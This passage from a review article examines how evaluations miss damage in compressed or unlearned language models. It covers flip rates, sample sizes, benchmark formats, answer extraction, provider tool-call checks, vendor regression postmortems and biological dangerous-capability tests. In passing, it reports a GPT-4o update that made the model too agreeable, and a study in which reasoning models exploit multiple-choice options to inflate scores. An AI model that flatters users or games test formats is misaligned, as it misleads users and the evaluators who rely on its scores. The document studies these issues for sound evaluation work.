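About half of the wrong answers that changed, or 2.4% of all questions, became correct. The 4-bit version's score therefore fell by only 0.8 points, although nearly 6% of its results switched between right and wrong.

The 4-bit model's answers changed most often on questions where the original model's top option led by a small margin. This supports the prediction that damage first changes answers where one option is barely ahead, at least when the damage comes from rounding. A changed answer therefore isn't necessarily a sign of lost knowledge. A model that barely prefers the right option may have been guessing, and a wrong answer that becomes right may be another lucky guess.

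An answer counts as a flip only if it changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. To measure smaller shifts, Dutta and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between the original and compressed models' predictions at every token of every option, then averaged the results. KL divergence is never negative, so changes in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. Across models and compression methods, the average KL divergence on MMLU had a rank correlation of 0.981 with flips. A developer who has only a list of right and wrong results can therefore reasonably use flips instead.

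### Weak evidence about conversations

Dutta and colleagues also argue that a model with many flips writes worse. They used MT-Bench, a chatbot test with 80 two-turn questions, and had GPT-4 rate the answers out of ten. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 7.43 before quantization, and its six quantized versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. The loss was larger in the second turn than in the first. With 4-bit GPTQ, the first-turn score fell from 7.50 to 7.21, and the second-turn score fell from 7.35 to 6.39.

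However, the smaller models don't fit this pattern. Llama-2-7B-chat with SmoothQuant had the highest flip rate on MMLU, but its MT-Bench score did not change. Llama-2-13B-chat improved from 6.52 to 6.81 at 4 bits. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's ratings, but the same noise must affect the losses. The 70B model lost 0.2 points even with the 8-bit method that flipped only 0.3% of its MMLU results. Some of the decline in the two largest models is probably real, since every quantized version scored below its original, but MT-Bench is too noisy to show that flips predict the decline.

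The researchers also read the 70B model's answers themselves. In one case, the 4-bit version ignored an instruction to begin a story with a given sentence. They chose their ten printed examples from about 30 questions with similar problems, and they acknowledge that their reading was subjective.

### Written answers flip too

Flips also occur outside multiple choice. The table shows what happened when Dutta and colleagues quantized Llama-2-70B-chat to 4 bits. In TriviaQA, the model writes its own answers to short factual questions.

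| Test | Format | Change in score (points) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Option scoring | −0.8 | 2.8% |
| MMLU | Option scoring | −0.8 | 5.7% |
| WinoGrande | Option scoring | 0.0 | 5.8% |
| TriviaQA | Short written answer | −1.3 | 4.7% |
| GSM8K | Written solution | +0.9 | 18.3% |

The GSM8K average hid the most change. Cohere's Command R+ is an even clearer case. Its 8-bit version scored 69.5% on GSM8K, exactly the same as the original, but 12.4% of the results flipped. A developer who replaced MMLU with GSM8K but looked only at the average would have missed these changes too.

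Some of these flips involve no lasting damage. In Du and colleagues' tests, switching between 16-bit number formats alone changed 19 of 100 GSM8K results. A flip rate on a written test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often results flip between two runs of the unaltered model.

The flip rate compares results within a single format, unlike the paired experiments, so a high flip rate on MMLU does not show that multiple choice has hidden a loss of reasoning.

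### Thousands of public comparisons

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for the same canceling in results others had published. The paper covers 1,707 comparisons, each between an original model and a quantized copy on one task. Most come from the Open LLM Leaderboard's archive of models from around 2023, and the other 309 come from one company's quantized versions of Llama 3.1. Singh compared results only where both models had received exactly the same prompt, and excluded some leaderboard entries because the original and the quantized copy had answered different questions.

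In the median comparison, 12.0% of results flipped, while the median difference in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they differed on individual questions. The most extreme case was an MMLU subject with 198 questions, where 34 results went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

| Source of the comparisons | Number | Median flips | Median difference in accuracy (points) |
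|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,398 | 13.7% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 releases | 309 | 4.8% | 0.9 |

Flips and accuracy differences were both almost three times smaller in the newer models, so quantization in these releases seems gentler. But the ratio of flips to accuracy differences, about five to one, depends on the number of questions as well as on compression. If 12% of results flip between two equally good models on a 200-question test, chance alone would typically produce an accuracy difference of about 2 points. On a longer test, that difference would shrink while the flip rate stayed the same, so the ratio would grow.

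The collection also includes written tests. The median flip rate was 14.0% on MMLU and 14.1% on MATH, compared with 7.7% on GSM8K and 4.5% on HellaSwag. These figures may come from different models, so they can't be used to rank the benchmarks, but they are no evidence that averages hide more in multiple choice than in written mathematics.

Singh warns that the collection describes published scores, not quantization in general. People chose which models to submit to the leaderboard, and the company behind the Llama 3.1 versions tested its own products.

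### How many questions a claim of equality needs

To claim that two models are equally good, a developer needs to set a margin (the largest difference they are willing to ignore) and use enough test questions to rule out anything larger. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a very small test will rarely detect one.

Singh's method gives each question a value of +1 if only the compressed model answers it correctly, −1 if only the original does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the difference in accuracy. If the models are equally good, the variance per question equals the flip rate f. For a margin m, the required number of questions is

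n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · f / m²

The 1.645 sets a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a model whose score differs by the full margin. The 0.842 is supposed to give two equally good models an 80% chance of passing. With MMLU's median flip rate of 14% and a margin of 2 points, the calculation is

n = 6.183 × 0.14 / 0.02² ≈ 2,164 questions

Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple the number to about 8,660. MMLU has enough questions for either.

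These figures are somewhat too low because the models have to pass two tests, one to rule out that the compressed model is worse by the margin and one to rule out that it is better by the margin. With 2,164 questions, equally good models would pass both only about 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises the requirement to about 3,000 questions. A real difference between the models would raise it further.

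This limitation particularly affects the tests that often reveal damage to reasoning, because many of them have few problems. At the median flip rate for MATH, the 500 problems in MATH-500 are enough to show that accuracy is unchanged only to within about 5 points, and HumanEval has even fewer problems. A developer could therefore have good statistical evidence that MMLU accuracy is unchanged but almost none about long written solutions.

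In 1,207 of the 1,707 public comparisons, the results could neither establish equality to within 2 points nor show a significant difference.

### Claims with no margin

To see whether developers meet this standard, Singh collected 17 statements that a compressed model performs about as well as its original. Seven came from papers on compression methods, seven from model cards or official blogs, and three from companies that provide software for running models. Singh dropped one statement because the recorded quotation did not appear in the source.

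None of the remaining 16 sources stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six cited a figure the developers had calculated after running the test. No source released question-by-question results for the tasks its claim covered, so outsiders couldn't count the flips or check the comparison.

The claims may still be true. Five sources gave too little information for a numerical check. Singh judged that 10 of the other 11 had used enough questions for a margin of 2 points. The exception, the original GPTQ paper, used 1,838 questions when an estimated 2,010 were needed, but it would have had enough if the assumed flip rate had been slightly lower. Allowing properly for both tests would raise all of these requirements by almost 40%, so some of the 10 might also fall short.

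The audit is small, and Singh does not treat it as an estimate for the whole field. Its clearest finding is that without a file of individual results, which takes up only a few megabytes, nobody can distinguish a model that barely changed from one whose gains and losses cancelled out. The file also needs a record of how the grader worked, since a different rule for extracting answers raised one unchanged model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

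### The same model from different providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can run the model and sell access to it. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, received complaints that the model used tools less reliably on some of these companies' services. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each service and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

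The test measures schema accuracy, the share of tool calls that have the required form. It also measures trigger similarity, an F1 score for whether the provider's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. Extra or missed calls lower this score. Because the models sample tokens randomly, Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% similarity when compared with itself, so Moonshot accepts scores above 80%. The table gives some of the results from November 15, 2025.

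| Kimi K2 0905 | Tool calls | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

The differences are far larger than the variation between repeated runs of the official service. Groq would have passed a test of schema accuracy alone, since all its tool calls were valid, but it did not make them on the same requests as Moonshot.

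At least one such gap came from errors in handling prompts and tool calls, rather than from a provider quantizing the model too heavily. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's investigation of the problem in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. At first, Kimi K2 made 218 successful tool calls on the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The prompts lacked the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, vLLM turned some empty messages into stray text, and its parser rejected valid calls whose labels had an unexpected form. Repairing the prompts raised the number of successful calls to 1,007 without any change to the weights.

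Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service blocks such calls by restricting which tokens the model can choose, but vLLM did not, so Moonshot's perfect score partly reflects this filter. In the November results, six services and programs had schema accuracies between 72% and 76%, and the missing filter may explain much of that cluster. Jang and colleagues' 4-bit Gemma agent also called tools it didn't have, so this kind of error is weak evidence that a provider has damaged the weights.

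Replaying the tool requests revealed these faults because it checked the exact form of the output. Option scoring would have been a poor substitute because it doesn't run the parser.

Moonshot AI had added more tests by April 2026, when it released Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many early complaints to incorrect sampling settings. The company found subtler problems when it compared its service with others on LiveBenchmark, and it found that such gaps were widespread. Its new checks include AIME 2025, with up to 98,304 tokens per answer, because long outputs reveal cache errors and quantization damage "that short benchmarks hide".

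This is close to what Liu and colleagues found in their controlled tests, but Moonshot AI gives no scores for a provider that passed a short test and failed AIME. The checks are evidence of what an experienced developer thinks is worth testing, but they don't measure how much short tests miss. They also take a lot of compute, with a full run taking about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

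### Regressions that developers' evaluations missed

Developers sometimes make a model worse by changing the system around it. The following accounts show how a company's own tests can miss a noticeable decline, although the reported causes don't include pruning or quantization.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that affected its Claude models in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to servers with the wrong configuration, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third was in an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes left out the most probable one.

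User reports led to the discovery. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, much as the 4-bit agents in Jang and colleagues' study did. Rare faults also have little effect on an average score. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, a benchmark with one request per question loses at most about 0.8 points, even if every affected answer fails. Option scoring couldn't have revealed the dropped tokens because it generates no text. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

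Users of the coding agent Claude Code encountered a different set of problems in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three product changes.

- In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. Its evaluations had shown slightly worse results, which it accepted in return for faster answers. It reversed the change after users complained.
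- Later that month, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. The agent kept working but gradually lost track of why it had made its choices. Automated tests and internal use both missed this, and user reports brought it to light.
- In April, a new instruction told the model to keep its text short. Several weeks of testing found no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them.

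Of these cases, the deleted reasoning is the most relevant to multistep reasoning. A benchmark that starts a new session for each question can't detect this fault, because it appears only after an hour's pause. The engineers found the drop from the short-text instruction when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran more kinds of tests, so a better choice of evaluations could have caught it before release.

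User feedback has weaknesses too, because users can prefer a worse model. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too agreeable. The update's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. This example involves a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability.

Complaints about a deployed model don't always mean that it has a large hidden fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex investigated users' reports that it was getting worse. The team found no single major cause. When it ran evaluations separately on each type of hardware, it found slightly worse results on some older machines and removed those machines. It also found a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model can choose. The bug affected fewer than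 0.25% of sessions, and the team linked it to reports of answers switching language mid-sentence.

Other evaluations showed that Codex became less accurate when it had to summarize and clear its earlier conversation several times in a long session. Tibo suggests that part of the apparent decline came from people using this feature more often. If so, the average user's experience could get worse without any change to the model, and only a test with repeated summarizing in one session would show why.

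## Which formats detect damage and which mislead

A developer who doubts a multiple-choice score has to choose another test, but the alternatives also have faults. Several studies have compared test formats directly, though mostly on undamaged models.

### Options before or after the reasoning

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks in five presentations:

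- the options alone, with the question hidden
- the question and options together, followed by reasoning
- the question alone, with reasoning and a written answer
- the question alone, with reasoning, and only then the options
- a list in which "No other option is correct" replaced one of the options

The study reports that every model above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30–40 points higher when it saw the options before reasoning than when it had no options, and that the gap was even larger for reasoning models. That can't be true of OpenAI's o3, which answered 77.3% of the questions correctly without options and so could gain at most 22.7 points.

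Guessing explains some of the gap. To remove its effect, Raman and colleagues calculate, for questions with k options,

exploitation = (score with options − 1/k) − score without options · (k − 1)/k

Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly without seeing options and guesses among four options on the rest. It should score 70% on multiple choice. If it scores 92%, the 22-point difference is its exploitation. Nearly every model scored higher with options than guessing could explain.

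Models also sometimes worked out a wrong answer and then picked the option closest to it, but this accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

The grading may have exaggerated the gap. The researchers graded written answers with fixed rules, which could mark a right answer wrong if it came in an unexpected form, whereas an option letter is easier to recognize. The 30–40 points are therefore better treated as a rough upper estimate of how much the options help.

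When models reasoned first and saw the options only afterwards, multiple choice remained a good guide to their written performance. This finding applies best to models that can pick a letter without further reasoning. Most reasoning models start reasoning again once they see the options, which gives them another chance to use them. Qwen3 was an exception because the researchers could turn off its reasoning for the last step.

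Replacing the right answer with "No other option is correct" lowered accuracy by 2 to 15 points, but this option also introduces a bias. When reasoning models saw the options without the question, they chose it 56% of the time, although it was right 25% of the time.

The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents the mistake it made. An engineer therefore can't safely infer from a model's wrong choices whether an alteration has harmed arithmetic, reading or something else.

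None of the 27 models was pruned, quantized or unlearned, so the options could matter more or less for a damaged model. In Wen and colleagues' paired pruning test, showing the options protected the pruned model's answers. But the 2-bit Qwen3-8B often failed to finish its reasoning on GPQA, and showing the options can't help when a model never reaches the point of choosing one.

Another way to make multiple-choice tests stricter is to grade the explanation as well as the letter. In *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, 21 models had to justify their choices on GPQA and on 500 questions about Amazon's cloud services. Their scores were 10 to 45 points lower than when only the letter was graded. Some of the lost points may come from poor explanations of answers that weren't guesses, so the drop doesn't measure how often the models guessed.

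### What the options give away

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Accuracy without the question | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
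| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, yet its options revealed more about the correct answers than MMLU's did. A language model wrote many of the extra wrong options, and they may share a recognizable style.

A model doesn't necessarily use all these hints in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored just 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options. MMLU-Pro was also harder to exploit than MMLU for most of the models in Raman and colleagues' study. So harder options seem to reduce the problem for many models without removing it.

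*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) measures how much the options influence a model's choice when the question is present. The researchers took the model's two highest-scoring options and scored them again with the question removed. Suppose the log-probabilities are −4 and −5 with the question, and −6 and −6.7 without it. The top option leads by 1 with the question and by 0.7 without it, so the question adds only 0.3 to the lead. Cho, So and Lee count such a choice as driven mainly by the options.

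By this measure, the options determined about 50–60% of choices when the grader scored each option's full text separately, but only 20–40% when the prompt listed all the options. Dividing each option's score by its length did not help. Under full-text scoring, a damaged model that understood the questions less well could keep many of its choices if it still found the same options more natural. This is an inference, because Cho and colleagues compared models of different sizes and training, not damaged ones.

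### Comparing open answers with a reference

Removing the options prevents a model from exploiting them, but it leaves free text to grade. In answer matching, the model sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model, given the question and a reference answer, then decides whether the written answer means the same as the reference. The second model doesn't need to solve the problem itself, unlike a model that judges answers without a reference.

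To test this, Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, where a program can check written answers reliably. They compared several grading methods with that program using Scott's π, which corrects agreement for chance:

π = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two graders each mark half of the answers correct, they will agree half the time by chance. Agreement on 90% of the answers then gives a π of 0.8.

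| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B chooses from the list | 0.26 |
| Full-text option scoring | 0.07 |

Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the low agreement shows that it often gave credit on different questions. Similar averages can hide such differences, just as they can hide flips.

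The 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice mostly reflects questions where the model got the multiple-choice version right and the written version wrong (85% of the disagreements), not a grader misreading the letters. An undamaged model can therefore make many errors that look like recognition-only errors, so a developer needs to test the original model in both formats too and count only the failures that appear after the alteration. The 0.07 for full-text scoring also comes from competition mathematics, where a model has little chance without written steps. Full-text scoring may be a better guide to simple factual recall.

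People graded 800 responses from four leading models to questions with answers in ordinary language. The analysis included 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond that made sense without options and had only one right answer. Recent matching models, even small ones, agreed with the human graders almost as well as the graders agreed with each other.

When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged answers without a reference answer, over 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. Such a judge could easily hide damage if the altered model still writes fluently but gets more facts wrong.

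In a comparison of 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice with written reasoning, because the models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider. Scoring only the option letters is still much cheaper, since the models don't have to write anything.

The method needs questions with a single right answer. Removing unsuitable questions cut the two datasets by more than half and shifted them towards science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept vague answers or several answers at once. A damaged model may give such answers even when nobody is trying to game the matcher. Wen and colleagues' pruned model answered "the 15th century" instead of "Around 1427", so the matcher's instructions need to specify in advance how precise an answer must be.

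### The case for converting written tests

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) recommend the opposite change in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*. They turned GSM8K into a multiple-choice test, with wrong answers from 60 open models as the other options. They graded it by option letter, so the models wrote nothing. Testing Qwen1.5-32B took 13 minutes instead of seven hours, and every answer was readable.

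Across models, scores on the two versions correlated at 0.86. The correlation was only 0.71 when the wrong options were random numbers, so using realistic mistakes as wrong options made a better test. Changing the wrong options or their order had little effect on the scores.

Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, extended the idea to other subjects. They followed eight models through training and compared the written tests with two versions that take less compute: multiple choice with full-text scoring, and a measure of only the probability of the right answer. The table gives each version's average correlation with the written test.

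| Written test | Multiple choice | Right answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | −0.58 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| HumanEval | 0.86 | −0.19 |

Multiple choice tracked progress fairly well, and the faster versions cut evaluation time by a factor of 35 on average. The probability of the right answer alone was a poor guide to progress outside GSM8K, because it doesn't show whether wrong answers have also become more or less probable. Hangya and colleagues want a quick way to monitor training, not a replacement for written tests. Balepur and colleagues also prefer written answers but see no need to abandon multiple choice, and suggest scoring rules that discourage guessing.

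This is a good reason to use multiple choice when a developer has many healthy models to compare. But neither study lists a pruned, quantized or unlearned model among those it tested, and a strong correlation across healthy models may not hold for damaged ones. During training, a model usually gets better at both choosing answers and writing them out. Damage can hurt one skill much more than the other. Without its last seven layers, Qwen kept 60% of its above-chance MMLU score but only 15% of its GSM8K score.

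Converting a test to multiple choice can also discard evidence of damage. Zhang and colleagues found that unreadable answers often came from meaningless repetition, which they reasonably treated as an obstacle to grading. But repetition may be a damaged model's main symptom. Chen and colleagues' low-bit Qwen3-0.6B ended most of its MATH-500 solutions in repeated phrases, which a version of the test scored only by answer letter would not have shown.

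The converted test may also miss damage in weaker models. Mistral-7B averaged 31.7% on multiple-choice GSM8K, only 6.7 points above guessing. If damage removed a quarter of that margin, the score would fall by 1.7 points, not much more than the 1.1-point standard deviation between versions of the test with different answer options.

The missing experiment is to run both versions of GSM8K on a model before and after pruning, ideally a model that starts well above chance on the multiple-choice version, such as LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 61.1%.

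### False alarms from written tests

Written tests can make an undamaged model look damaged, because scores can vary widely with the rule used to extract the final answer from the text. When Singh changed the extraction rule, one unaltered model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, a larger difference than any compression effect in that study.

This example covers only one model and one test, but the problem isn't unusual. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored the same GSM8K solutions from Qwen3-8B using three rules for extracting the answer. The score was 90.4% when the rule took the last number, 87.9% when it took the number after the answer marker, and 54.6% when it looked for certain phrases or an equals sign.

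Altering a model can change how it presents its answers, so a rule for extracting those answers may make different mistakes with the altered model than with the original. This can make a comparison of their scores unfair. *vSkipper* (2026) tested a model that skips some of its layers as it runs. On GSM8K, the model scored 5.5 points below the original under one extraction rule and 5.3 points above it under another.

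Both rules caused errors. The altered model often wrote its confidence after the answer, as in "594" followed by "Confidence: 95%", so the rule that took the last number graded 95 instead of 594. The stricter rule accepted only a plain number after the marker, so it rejected answers such as "$21" and failed to parse about a fifth of the original model's answers.

*zip2zip++* (2026) found a similar effect in models that process text in a compressed form. With an earlier compression method, Phi-3.5-mini's GSM8K score fell from 37% to 4% under a strict scoring rule and from 75% to 36% under a flexible one. The model therefore kept 11% or 48% of its original score, depending on the rule. The compressed models rarely wrote the expected marker, even when their answers were right.

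Both studies settled on a combined rule that takes the marked answer if there is one and otherwise the last number. In *vSkipper*, this rule chose a wrong marked answer over a right last number in less than 1% of responses. It is a sensible default, but it can pick up an irrelevant number when a damaged model never finishes its solution.

The rule for extracting answers can also determine which of two compression methods looks better. In *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026), one method of quantizing the key-value cache beat another under a strict rule, but under a flexible rule the two produced 816 and 818 correct answers. When *Steering Under Compression* (2026) corrected the grader in a study of quantized models, 1,644 GSM8K results changed from wrong to right.

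Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness when the model writes its choice. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a search pattern failed to find an answer in 94.1% of EuroLLM-1.7B's responses on MMLU, compared with 1.2% for the 9-billion-parameter version. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test on which Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% because the program stopped it at the first line break, before it had finished reasoning. Without that stop, it scored 85.9%. A token limit that is too low has a similar effect. In Verma's tests, a 256-token limit cut a GSM8K score from 93.2% to 51.6%.

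Scoring the option letters avoids all these errors. According to *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), the default MMLU test in a widely used evaluation program never uses generated text. But Zhang and colleagues found that a common grading program could look up the wrong token when scoring letters, because many models have different tokens for "A" with and without a space before it.

False alarms don't explain the large losses after layer removal. In the Qwen model that Shrestha and colleagues pruned and retrained, formatting accounted for only about 2 of the 60 points lost. But a drop of 5 or 10 points is weak evidence of damage until someone has read a sample of the failed answers.

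### Measuring the change itself

A developer can also measure how much the altered model differs from the original by counting flips or calculating the KL divergence between their predictions. These measures reveal changes that cancel out in an average score, but not every change is harmful. When Dutta and colleagues added slight random noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B, its GSM8K score fell by only 0.4 points, although 8.2% of the results flipped.

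Perplexity can show that a model is damaged, but not which ability it has lost. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that some heavily quantized small models could still write rare words they could no longer define.

### Strengths and weaknesses of each format

In the table, E marks entries based on an experiment, and I marks entries inferred from how the format works. The costs are inferred from the procedures.

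| Format | Damage it detects | What it misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | Severe loss of knowledge (E) | Inability to write (E) | A changed preference for certain letters (I) | One run per question |
| Option-text likelihood | Some loss of everyday knowledge (E) | Poorer understanding, if the options favor the right answer (I) | A changed preference for certain wording or lengths (I) | One run per option |
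| Reasoning, then a letter | Reasoning that never finishes (E) | Mistakes the options help to correct (I) | Letters the grader can't find (E) | A full written solution |
| Short open answer | Answers the model can recognize but no longer write (E) | Breakdown later in a long text (I) | Right answers in unexpected words (E) | A few dozen tokens, plus a matcher |
| Long derivation | Lost arithmetic, faulty logic and repetition (E) | Bad reasoning that reaches the right number (I) | Poor extraction rules and short token limits (E) | Hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens |
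| Executable code | Small slips such as a mismatched bracket (E) | Bugs that the unit tests don't cover (I) | Extra text around a working program (I) | A written program and a safe place to run it |
| Agent task | Invalid tool calls, if the grader counts them (E) | Mistakes the agent recovers from (E) | Faults in the prompt or parser (E) | Many long conversations |
| Distance from the original | Changes that cancel out in an average (E) | Which ability has suffered (E) | Harmless changes (E) | Runs of both models on the same text |

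No single format makes up for the weaknesses of all the others. Long derivations come closest for multistep reasoning, but they need the most careful grading. Letter scoring is most useful for quickly rejecting badly damaged models, since a large drop is evidence of damage but a stable score doesn't rule it out.

### A minimal set of tests

The evidence supports a fairly small set of tests for an altered model:

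1. Run the original and altered models with the same software, prompts, token limits and graders. Verma cites a survey in which one model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five programs for running models. Test the original twice to learn how often its own results flip.
2. Score MMLU by option letter, correct it for chance and count flips. If the score drops sharply, the developer can stop there.
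3. Ask several hundred questions with a single right answer both by option letter and as open questions. Grade the open answers with a matching model that has the reference, and count new recognition-only errors.
4. Give the models mathematics problems that need long solutions. The original should solve most of them but not nearly all, so that a loss has room to show. Report accuracy under two extraction rules, along with the shares of unreadable and unfinished answers, and read at least 50 of the new failures.
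5. Add one task from the model's intended use, such as programs that must pass unit tests or an agent task that counts every failed call.

After unlearning, the developer should repeat the third and fourth steps with a sentence about the removed topic in front of each question, and have someone judge whether the answers are readable. Ling and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary questions may not trigger the damage.

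The two extraction rules help interpret a drop on the mathematics problems. If accuracy falls about equally under both, the loss is probably real. If it falls only under the strict rule, the altered model may simply have stopped using the expected format, which can still matter to a customer whose software depends on that format.

Singh recommends reporting the flips, the margin set in advance and the required sample size alongside the change in accuracy, and releasing the individual results. For GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and median flip rate of 7.7%, Singh's formula gives a margin of about 1.9 points. Allowing properly for both tests of equality widens it to about 2.2 points.

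A developer choosing between two similar compression methods should quantize the model several times with each, using different sample text each time. Singh compared 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ and drew the sample text for quantization five times. In five of eight comparisons, a different draw changed which method scored higher.

Nobody has tested this set of tests as a whole, but a developer can do so by deliberately damaging a copy of the model. Removing eight MLP layers, as He and colleagues did with Mistral-7B, should make the copy clearly fail the written tests. If it doesn't, the problems are too easy or the grader is faulty, and a good score from the model being evaluated would be weak evidence that its reasoning is intact.

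## What this means for measuring dangerous capabilities

A misleading test can do a different kind of harm when an evaluator uses it to check a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The evaluator is often looking for a low score, while a developer who compresses a model wants its scores not to drop.

### Two errors and the decisions they affect

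False credit means crediting a model with an ability it can't put into practice. Mistral-7B kept most of its MMLU score after losing eight MLP layers, although it could hardly write a correct answer to anything, and a multiple-choice virology test could mislead an evaluator in the same way. The opposite error, false absence, is to treat a failed test as proof that an ability is gone when it has only become harder to bring out. Wen and colleagues' pruned model, for example, often produced a "lost" answer within ten tries.

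| Decision | Effect of false credit | Effect of false absence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | The developer withholds a model that couldn't have done the harm | Outsiders restore a dangerous ability in a model they can keep forever |
| Claiming to have removed hazardous knowledge | The developer overlooks damage to harmless abilities | The knowledge comes back after more training or different questions |
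| Approving a compressed copy | Users get a model that fails at long tasks | The developer relaxes safeguards that the copy still needs |

For open-weight models, wrongly concluding that a dangerous capability is absent is much worse than wrongly concluding that it is present. A developer can release a withheld model later but can't recall a released one, and anyone who downloads it can train it further.

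A developer who claims to have removed knowledge from a model can wrongly take a WMDP score near 25% to mean the knowledge is gone and a stable MMLU score to prove that everything else still works. Retraining the model to see whether the knowledge returns is a stronger check, but the result depends on the kind of training, and a model that passes with one kind could easily fail with another. Fan and colleagues found that NPO and related methods generally held up better against training on part of the removed material, while RMU and related methods held up better against training on unrelated subjects.

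Tests run on the original model can understate the danger of a compressed copy. Compression rarely makes a model more capable, but the danger also depends on how often the model refuses. Suppose the original refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and gives useful help with 60% of the other five, or three requests. A less capable compressed copy that refuses only 80 and gives useful help with 50% of the other 20 would help with ten. If the original has been through unlearning, the compressed copy may also be more capable, because rounding the weights can undo part of the unlearning.

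### What Anthropic and OpenAI test

Multiple choice is now a small part of the leading developers' tests for biological risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The table gives some of the results for Mythos 5.1.

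| Test | What the model or the people do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | The model answers multiple-choice questions, some with images | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221 |
| Two long-form virology tasks | The model works through a long design process as an agent | 0.81 and 0.87, where anything above 0.80 is notable |
| DNA design test | The model writes designs that a program grades | Met all the criteria for one target of ten |
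| Expert red teaming | Biologists work with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 |

Anthropic also ran two tests of biological sequence modeling, one of which compared the model with 57 human participants. In a separate exercise, biologists worked with the model for 16 hours.

VCT, the only multiple-choice test in the table, lets the model reason in writing before it answers, so it doesn't use option scoring. Guessing also rarely works, because the model must select every correct answer, according to SecureBio, an organization that designs biosecurity tests. If a question had five statements, a model that guessed true or false for each would get the question right only once in 32 tries. A model that could no longer write coherently would probably do very badly on VCT. The worst failures of option scoring therefore matter more for unlearning and compression research than for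 these developers' main safety tests.

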